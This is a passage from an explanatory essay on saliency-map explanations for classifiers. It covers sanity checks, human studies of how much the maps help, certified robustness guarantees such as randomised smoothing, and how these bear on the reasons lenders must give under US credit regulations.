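A scrambled network still has its architecture, and a map that resembles the original may describe it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a picture, passes the results through a ReLU function and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

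where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel inside it has the same gradient. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even with random weights, and it is an accurate gradient all the same. An outline that survives scrambling might mean that the method ignores the weights, or that both networks respond to edges.

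Passing the tests also proves less than it might seem to, because software that printed new random scores every time would pass perfectly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some of the change in a map could come from added noise. In the same experiments, integrated gradients passed or failed depending on whether the software multiplied the gradients by the input, which fits the explanation above.

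Researchers still use the weight test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a vision transformer called HiT changed considerably after its weights were scrambled, although Pearson's correlation was higher than rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the learned weights, which they could do while still highlighting the wrong regions.

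### Automatic scores and human performance

A sensible appearance or a good automatic score may not prove that a map is useful, but researchers can measure whether the map helps people predict what the model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Its three main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening.

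Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without seeing any maps, and went through this cycle three times. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. Each person saw only one kind of map. Utility is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

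| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. The classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. A map highlighting the animal would have looked more sensible but been wrong. Of the methods, GradCAM helped people most with this classifier, but none helped them predict when another classifier would confuse two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where to look but not what mattered there, such as the shape of an ear.

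They also scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the prediction fell. This score did not predict utility. If anything, the most faithful methods helped people slightly less. But the comparison covered only six methods, and they differ in many other ways. For instance, GradCAM highlights broad regions, while a gradient map consists of scattered pixels.

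*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) included a measure of robustness. Its main analyses cover 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who each saw maps from GradCAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 trials, participants looked at three images of one ImageNet class with their maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and then judged which of six more images it would get right.

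The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with GradCAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. GradCAM's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, although it failed the scrambling tests.

Kares and colleagues measured robustness as the average change in a map's scores after small changes to the image, so their measure concerns saliency intensities. For GradCAM and LIME, less stable maps were associated with more accurate estimates by people, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They found no significant relation for guided backpropagation. For GradCAM, an increase of 0.01 in the measure was associated with an error about 3 points smaller.

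This is weak evidence against stability. The measure had only one value per trial for each kind of map, so the comparison covers only 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for some classes being easier to judge than others. Participants never saw a map before and after a small change, so it is hard to believe the researchers' suggestion that sensitive maps may let people see how a map reacts to such changes.

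In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed their own saliency maps rather than compare maps from different methods, which they noted also differ in complexity and appearance. Each of their 200 participants saw curves with 200 points and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The class depended on a peak or a valley 30 points long, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to. No AI was involved, so the researchers knew the right answer and the right explanation.

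In the experiment, the highlighted region covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one, depending on how far it was shifted sideways. Its colours and smoothness stayed the same. Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

| Share of the true region highlighted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

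Participants would score 50% by guessing. Their accuracy was clearly lower with maps at 70% quality than at 85% or 100%, but it was unclear whether accuracy differed between 85% and 100%. Lowering map quality from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, since most participants were already close to guessing. Even with perfect maps, many participants did no better than guessing.

A heatmap that moved by 9 of its 30 points thus lost most of its value. Baer and colleagues measured overlap with the correct region, and a map from before an attack may not be correct, so their result does not show that 70% top-k overlap is too low in general. Their study also does not favour either target. If two equally sized regions have uniform shading, their top-k overlap and cosine similarity are the same, so moving the region lowers both by the same amount.

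### A test that could decide

In a decisive experiment, the measures that change together in those heatmaps would have to change independently. The table shows maps that meet this requirement, for an artificial image with six regions. The original scores are the regions' true contributions to the model's output, in points.

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Top-3 overlap | ℓ2 distance | Cosine similarity |
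|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| Map P | 25 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 7.1 | 0.99 |
| Map Q | 30 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 67% | 7.1 | 0.99 |
| Map R | 70 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 45.4 | 0.78 |

P and Q are equally far from the original by ℓ2 distance, cosine similarity and both rank correlations, but only P keeps the top three features. P and R both keep the top three, but R's intensities are much further from the original's. If the top-k set is what matters, people should do equally well with P and R and worse with Q. If intensities matter, they should do equally well with P and Q and worse with R.

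The model would have to behave in the same way before and after the change to the input, or the changed map might be correct. As in the study by Baer and colleagues, the experimenters could ensure this by writing the model's rule themselves. Suppose it keeps its class as long as the uncovered regions contribute at least 50 points. Participants could then answer two kinds of question:

- Will the model keep its class if someone covers region 1? The right answer is yes, because 70 points remain. P and Q both suggest this, but someone who relied on R would expect only 30 points to remain and answer no.
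- Which three regions should one cover to lower the output most? The right answer is 1, 2 and 3. P and R both suggest this, but Q suggests 1, 2 and 4.

Either side could win if it chose the questions, so the experimenters should base them on what users of such maps need to do, and fix them before collecting data. They should also weigh mistakes by their consequences. Choosing regions 1, 2 and 4 removes 70 points instead of 75, which may hardly matter, but misjudging whether the class will change could be serious.

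Each participant should see only one kind of map and not know how the experimenters altered it. All the maps should have the same printed colour scale, with no clipping, top-k cut-off or overlap figures. One control group could see no map and another could see a map unrelated to the model, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. Because the form of a display changes what people read from it, the experimenters should repeat the test with bars and with a list of three regions.

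Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many, or 200 per group. One display needs six groups (the original map, P, Q, R and the two controls), so it would take 1,200 people, about as many as Colin and colleagues recruited. Groups of 200 would also help to show that two maps are equally useful to people, which each side predicts for one of the pairs.

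Real attacks may rarely change a map on only one of the two measures. The experimenters could attack many images, compare each pair of maps on both measures, and select at random from the pairs that match on one and differ on the other. They would still need to know what the model uses in each image, for example by training it on images where they planted the deciding feature.

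## What each target asks a reader to trust

A refusal letter that lists Savings, Income and Education can lead an applicant to four different beliefs. She may think that these were the main features behind the decision, that they are listed in order of importance, that Savings counted twice as much as Income, or that Savings raised her probability of refusal by a certain amount. Each belief depends on a different part of the explanation staying stable.

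| Claim | What must stay stable | Measure that tests it | Change it would miss or barely register |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the main features | Which features are in the top-k set | Top-k overlap | Savings falls from 0.90 to 0.34 but stays in the set |
| They come in this order | The ranks of those features | Rank correlation among the top features | Savings stays first but loses almost all its lead |
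| Savings counts twice as much as Income | The proportions between scores | Cosine similarity | Every score halves |
| Savings raised the refusal probability by 0.30 | The size and sign of each score | Largest change in any unnormalised score | Features with scores of 0.41 and 0.40 swap places |

Large scores dominate cosine similarity, so it tests the third claim only roughly, and anyone who relies on a particular ratio should check that ratio directly.

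If the saliency intensities never changed, the other three claims would hold too. But guarantees always allow some change, and that change can swap the ranks of features with close scores.

Attacking an explanation can show that a claim fails, but not that it always holds, because a better attack might succeed. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that cover every input change up to a certain size. The certified radius in Proposition 4.5 provides such a guarantee for the second claim. Most other guarantees use randomised smoothing.

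### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes a saliency map change slowly by averaging. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. If each score $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the noise $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score of feature $i$ is

$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[h_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

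A small input change $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds still largely coincide, so most of the same inputs go into both averages. The remaining inputs cannot matter much because no score exceeds 1. The average therefore changes slowly even if the map of a single input jumps:

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}_i(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}_i(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma},$$

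where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a change of length 0.03, an average of 0.90 cannot fall below 0.87, and an average of 0.80 cannot rise above 0.84. The first feature is certain to stay ahead of the second.

This argument requires no assumptions about the network, but it applies only to the average map, which describes how the network treats a neighbourhood of inputs. This limit matters most for the claim about amounts. Averaged integrated gradients scores still satisfy a form of completeness, but they add up to the average prediction for the noisy copies, not the prediction the applicant received.

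### How many of the top features survive

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) used this idea to guarantee a minimum top-k overlap. They preferred ranks to magnitudes because software nearly always normalises saliency maps and often clips the highest scores. Normalising preserves proportions, so it is a good reason to give up the fourth claim but not the third.

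Their guarantee says that at least $i$ of the top $K$ features survive any change of length up to $\rho$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar{h}_{[i]}(x)\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar{h}_{[2K-i]}(x),$$

where $\bar{h}_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest average score. The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while another rises. For the lender's top three and $i=2$, the condition means that Savings and Income are sure to stay ahead of Spouse, Age and Race. Two of those three could then never enter the top three together, since that would leave only one place for Savings and Income.

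As published, the condition cannot certify that all the top features survive, because with $i=K$ it requires a score to exceed itself. The proof also works with $2K-i+1$ in place of $2K-i$. Education's score then only has to stay above Spouse's.

In practice, the software must estimate each average from a limited number of copies. The usual recommendation for SmoothGrad is 50. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, Levine and colleagues calculated that 50 copies could leave an error of 0.395 in an average, and the guarantee has to allow for this error twice. A pixel with an average of 0.90 could then not be guaranteed to stay ahead of any other. They instead used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031. The resulting guarantee holds with 95% probability.

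Ordinary SmoothGrad maps gave bounds too low to be useful. Levine and colleagues solved this with Sparsified SmoothGrad, which discards the intensities before averaging. In each noisy copy's map, it sets the highest-scoring pixels, a fixed share of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0. A version that kept most of the intensities and set only the top 1% of pixels to 1 gave bounds nearly as good. This suggests that ordinary SmoothGrad's bounds were low because a few extreme pixels had squeezed the other scores into a narrow range.

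A feature's score from Sparsified SmoothGrad is the share of noisy copies of the input in which that feature ranked in the top group. Suppose Savings has a saliency of 0.90 and Income 0.05 in every copy, and both always rank in the top two. Both then get a score of 1. A reader who takes these scores as intensities would think the two features mattered equally, although the saliency of Savings was 18 times that of Income.

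If each copy's map marks $K/2$ pixels, these averages add up to $K/2$, so fewer than $K$ pixels can average more than one half. A pixel marked in at least half the copies will therefore stay in the top $K$, provided that the number of copies is very large and the attack is very small compared with the noise.

The ImageNet tests covered the top 20% of values, about 30,000 per photograph. A guaranteed overlap is reassuring only if it is well above the 20% expected by chance. The guarantee also doesn't identify which pixels will stay in the top 20%. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) later introduced a method with a tighter bound, which improved robustness by about 10%.

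Levine and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST to keep the squared ℓ2 distance between maps small. This raised top-k overlap under attack from 57% to more than 80%, whereas ordinary adversarial training raised it only to 59%. The result is another case where penalizing changes in intensities preserved the top features, though the training gives no guarantee.

### Important, unimportant or undecided

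A guarantee for each pixel comes closer to what a reader wants to know. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, divide the pixels of each noisy map into the top $K$ percent and the rest. If a pixel falls into the same group in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they leave it undecided. The certificate holds for input changes shorter than

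$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Their usual settings were $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, which give a radius of 0.10. They estimated the shares from 100 copies per image and allowed an error probability of 0.1%.

The method works with any way of computing saliency scores, and its undecided group handles near ties sensibly. In the lender's example, the method might certify Savings and Income as important and Race and Age as unimportant, while leaving Education and Spouse undecided. A fixed top-three list would have to include either Education or Spouse and omit the other.

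Anani and colleagues tested 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers. When they computed the maps at the level of the input pixels, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had by far the most certified pixels. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, while LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. Integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. Its scores best support a claim about amounts, but they could not support even a claim about which pixels were important, at least for unmodified networks and this amount of noise.

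One hundred copies are far fewer than 8,192, but each copy may need a lot of computation. RISE used 6,000 random masks for every map, so a single certified explanation required 600,000 runs of the network. Because sampling took so much computation, the researchers used only 100 images. Using only 100 copies also limits how strict the test can be. At $\tau=0.95$, no method had any certified pixels. A pixel whose true share is exactly 0.95 would fall into the same group in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, so even complete agreement could not meet the 0.1% limit.

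These certificates leave out the intensities. A certified pixel could score slightly more than an uncertified one or a thousand times as much. Anani and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups do not reflect the absolute values of the scores, but they consider relative ranks the important part of an explanation. They recover some detail by certifying the same map for the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% and overlaying the results in different shades, which gives about as many levels as people can tell apart by brightness. The levels are still bands of ranks, so a viewer cannot tell whether the top 5% scored twice as much as the next band or only a little more.

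### Limits on how far the scores can move

Some guarantees cover the scores themselves. For ReLU networks, Levine and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that calculates how far the input can move before any neuron switches on or off. Within that distance the gradient map stays the same, so all four claims still hold. The method applies only to plain gradients and guarantees nothing beyond that distance.

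The bound that Wang and Kong derived in 2023 limits how far the scores can change. Suppose it limits the ℓ2 distance between two integrated gradients maps to 0.10. If Savings contributed +0.30 to the applicant's refusal probability in one map, its contribution in the other would be between +0.20 and +0.40. The fourth claim needs this kind of guarantee, although features with close scores could still swap ranks.

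The bound assumes that the network is smooth and that the map changes linearly near the input. In tests with ℓ2 attacks, up to 6.2% of attacked maps moved further than the basic bound allows. Wang and Kong found no exceptions in more than 10 million attacks, but that result relies on a bound corrected for these cases. To correct it, they tried the input change that would do the most damage if the map were linear, and raised the bound if the map moved further than expected. The corrected bound is more realistic, but it is no longer proven, because a change in another direction might do more damage.

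The bound was also several times larger than the average change. For the best-protected CIFAR-10 network and input changes of length 0.1, the bound was 0.169, while attacks moved the maps by 0.024 on average. Measured as angles, the bound was 3.8 degrees and the attacks turned the map by 1.8 degrees. When attackers could change every pixel value by up to 0.1, the bound rose to 35 degrees and the attacks turned the map by 23 degrees.

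Calculating the bound requires a matrix with a row and a column for every input value, which would have nearly 23 billion entries for an ImageNet photograph. Wang and Kong reported results for ImageNet in 2023, but wrote a year later that the calculation becomes intractable for larger images and modern networks.

In 2024 they proposed a guarantee without these assumptions. They average the maps of inputs chosen uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the original, and state that the cosine similarity of two such averages is at least

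$$\frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2 + M^2 V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average map, $M$ is the largest size a single map can have, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume in only one of the two balls. For integrated gradients on MNIST and attacks of length 0.5, the formula gave between 0.30 and 0.51 for an undefended network, depending on $r$, and up to 0.64 for a defended one. On ImageNet it gave 0.26 to 0.30, which allows the map to turn by more than 70 degrees.

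An example contradicts the formula. Suppose the two balls barely overlap, every map in the first is (1, 0), and almost every map in the second is (0, 1). The averages are nearly at right angles, so their cosine similarity is close to zero, but the formula gives 0.45.

The ImageNet tests come very close to this situation. In 150,528 dimensions, a ball of radius 3.5 shares almost none of its volume with a copy shifted by 0.5. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, the two would share about 5%. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because the overlap of two Gaussian distributions depends only on the distance between their centers divided by $\sigma$, however many pixels there are.

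A rule in Wang and Kong's own 2023 paper points to the error. The rule converts a limit on ℓ2 distance into one on cosine similarity, but it applies only if the possible change is no larger than the map itself. Under that rule, any value below 0.71 from the 2024 formula guarantees nothing, and all the MNIST and ImageNet values are below 0.71. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each combination of settings and never found a similarity below the stated limit, so their smoothed maps may well be stable in practice, though the formula doesn't prove it.

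The table compares the settings of these guarantees and what each one requires. The fourth column shows how much each pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, would change if the attacker spread the input change evenly over the image.

| Guarantee | Claim it concerns | Length of input change | Change per pixel value | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Main features, as a share | 0.03 (ImageNet) | 0.02 | 8,192 maps |
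| Anani and colleagues | Main features, for each pixel | 0.10 (ImageNet) | 0.07 | 100 maps |
| Wang and Kong (2023) | Amounts and proportions | 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 0.5 | A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix |
| Wang and Kong (2024) | Proportions | 0.5 to 2.0 (ImageNet) | 0.3 to 1.3 | 100,000 maps |

The 2024 paper gives a time of about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. This is hard to reconcile with 100,000 maps, since one graphics card would have to compute more than 6,000 of them per second.

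All these changes are much smaller than those in the first attacks on saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 and found significant damage even at 2. A map guaranteed against changes of the sizes in the table can therefore still lose most of its top pixels to an attack that nobody would notice.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to give applicants a short list of reasons for an adverse decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that her credit score was too low. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no required number of reasons but considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the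 applicant".

The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) contains a sample form on which the lender ticks reasons such as "Length of employment". The ticks show which reasons applied but not which mattered most, so a lender who fills in the form makes only the first of the four claims. The form was still in the regulation when CustomsMobile checked its copy on 24 August 2026.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender refuses credit partly because of a credit score. According to a federal notice reproduced by Justia (2024), the lender must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. The Act defines key factors as a list in order of their importance to the score, so the lender also makes the second claim. Neither law requires the lender to state how much each reason contributed.

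Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. They remove liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. They also narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons, and the guidance about four reasons was still in the CFPB's interpretation in August 2026. A pending lawsuit, reported in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, seeks to overturn the amendments.

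Credit denials are probably the best case for the top-k view, because the applicant sees only a short list of reasons. The guidance also suggests a sensible upper limit for $k$. A lender that uses saliency scores to choose the reasons should rank features by their signed scores, since a feature that counted in the applicant's favour is not a reason for refusing her.

But the lender still needs the intensities to decide what counts as a principal reason. With scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, only Savings counts. With 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, all three features do, so the letter should list three reasons instead of one, even though the ranking is the same. Anani and colleagues can leave a pixel undecided, but the lender has to either include Education in the letter or leave it out, even if Education and Spouse have almost the same score.

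### When the reader needs the amounts

An auditor checking whether the lender's classifier uses race needs different information. Race ranks last in the original map, so no short list of reasons would include it, and even measures of the whole map would barely change if its score fell to zero.

The auditor needs a limit on changes in the score for Race itself. If the map changes linearly near the input, a change of length up to $\epsilon$ can move feature $i$'s score by at most

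$$|I_i(x+\delta) - I_i(x)| \le \|H_i(x)\|_2\,\epsilon,$$

where $H_i(x)$ again contains the rates at which that score changes. If $\|H_i(x)\|_2$ is 0.2 for Race and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the score can move by no more than 0.01. A reported 0.1 would then stay between 0.09 and 0.11. The limit for the whole map is never tighter and could be many times wider.

Even with such a limit, the auditor's score would still depend on the method and its baseline. The classifier might also have no feature for race but use a postcode that closely tracks it, in which case the score for race would be perfectly stable at zero. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to look for such proxies under the amended rules, and to continue analysing disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still cover it. Comparing the classifier's decisions across groups would be a better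 way to analyse disparate impact than relying on the explanation.

### The explanation that never changes

Suppose the lender's software gives every applicant the same scores: 1.2 for Savings, 0.8 for Income, 0.7 for Education and so on. Under any attack, top-k overlap is 100%, cosine similarity and rank correlation are both 1, and the ℓ2 distance is zero. Features with different scores keep their order however much the input changes. But the software doesn't use the classifier at all, so its explanation is worthless. It would also break the rule in the CFPB interpretation that reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

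Anani and colleagues tested gradient and guided backpropagation maps computed at a network's last spatial layer instead of its input. For the convolutional networks, these maps had the highest rates of certified pixels, but they were nearly constant grid patterns. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers combined four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The two methods did no better than chance at highlighting the photograph of the class they were supposed to explain.

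Smoothing can make an explanation depend less on its input. Wang and Kong point out that as the radius of the ball they average over grows without limit, the averages for any two inputs become identical and their cosine similarity reaches 1. The map then no longer depends on the input. With the Gaussian method, a certified radius of 1.0 at $\tau=0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which would leave little of the original picture visible in an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

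Moderate smoothing does not always do this much harm. In Wang and Kong's test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the share of saliency in the correct part of a grid was 0.409 for uniformly smoothed integrated gradients and 0.402 for the unsmoothed maps.

An accurate explanation sometimes has to change after a small change in the input. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with savings under £1,000 without looking at anything else, and refuses anyone else who earns less than £20,000. An applicant who earns £15,000 is refused because of her savings if she has £999, but because of her income if she has £1,001. An explanation that gives the same one reason in both cases must be wrong in one of them. Averaging the explanations over noisy copies of her application would give each reason about half the weight in both cases, which is stable but describes neither decision.

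Faithfulness therefore needs its own tests, like those Chen and colleagues ran on R2ET, but these can mislead too. Anani and colleagues deleted the certified pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. At the input layer, it fell fastest with RISE and LRP, which had also done well on stability and location. At the last layer, it also fell steeply with gradients and guided backpropagation, even though their maps were almost constant. Anani and colleagues suspect that removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupted the classifier regardless of what the pixels showed.
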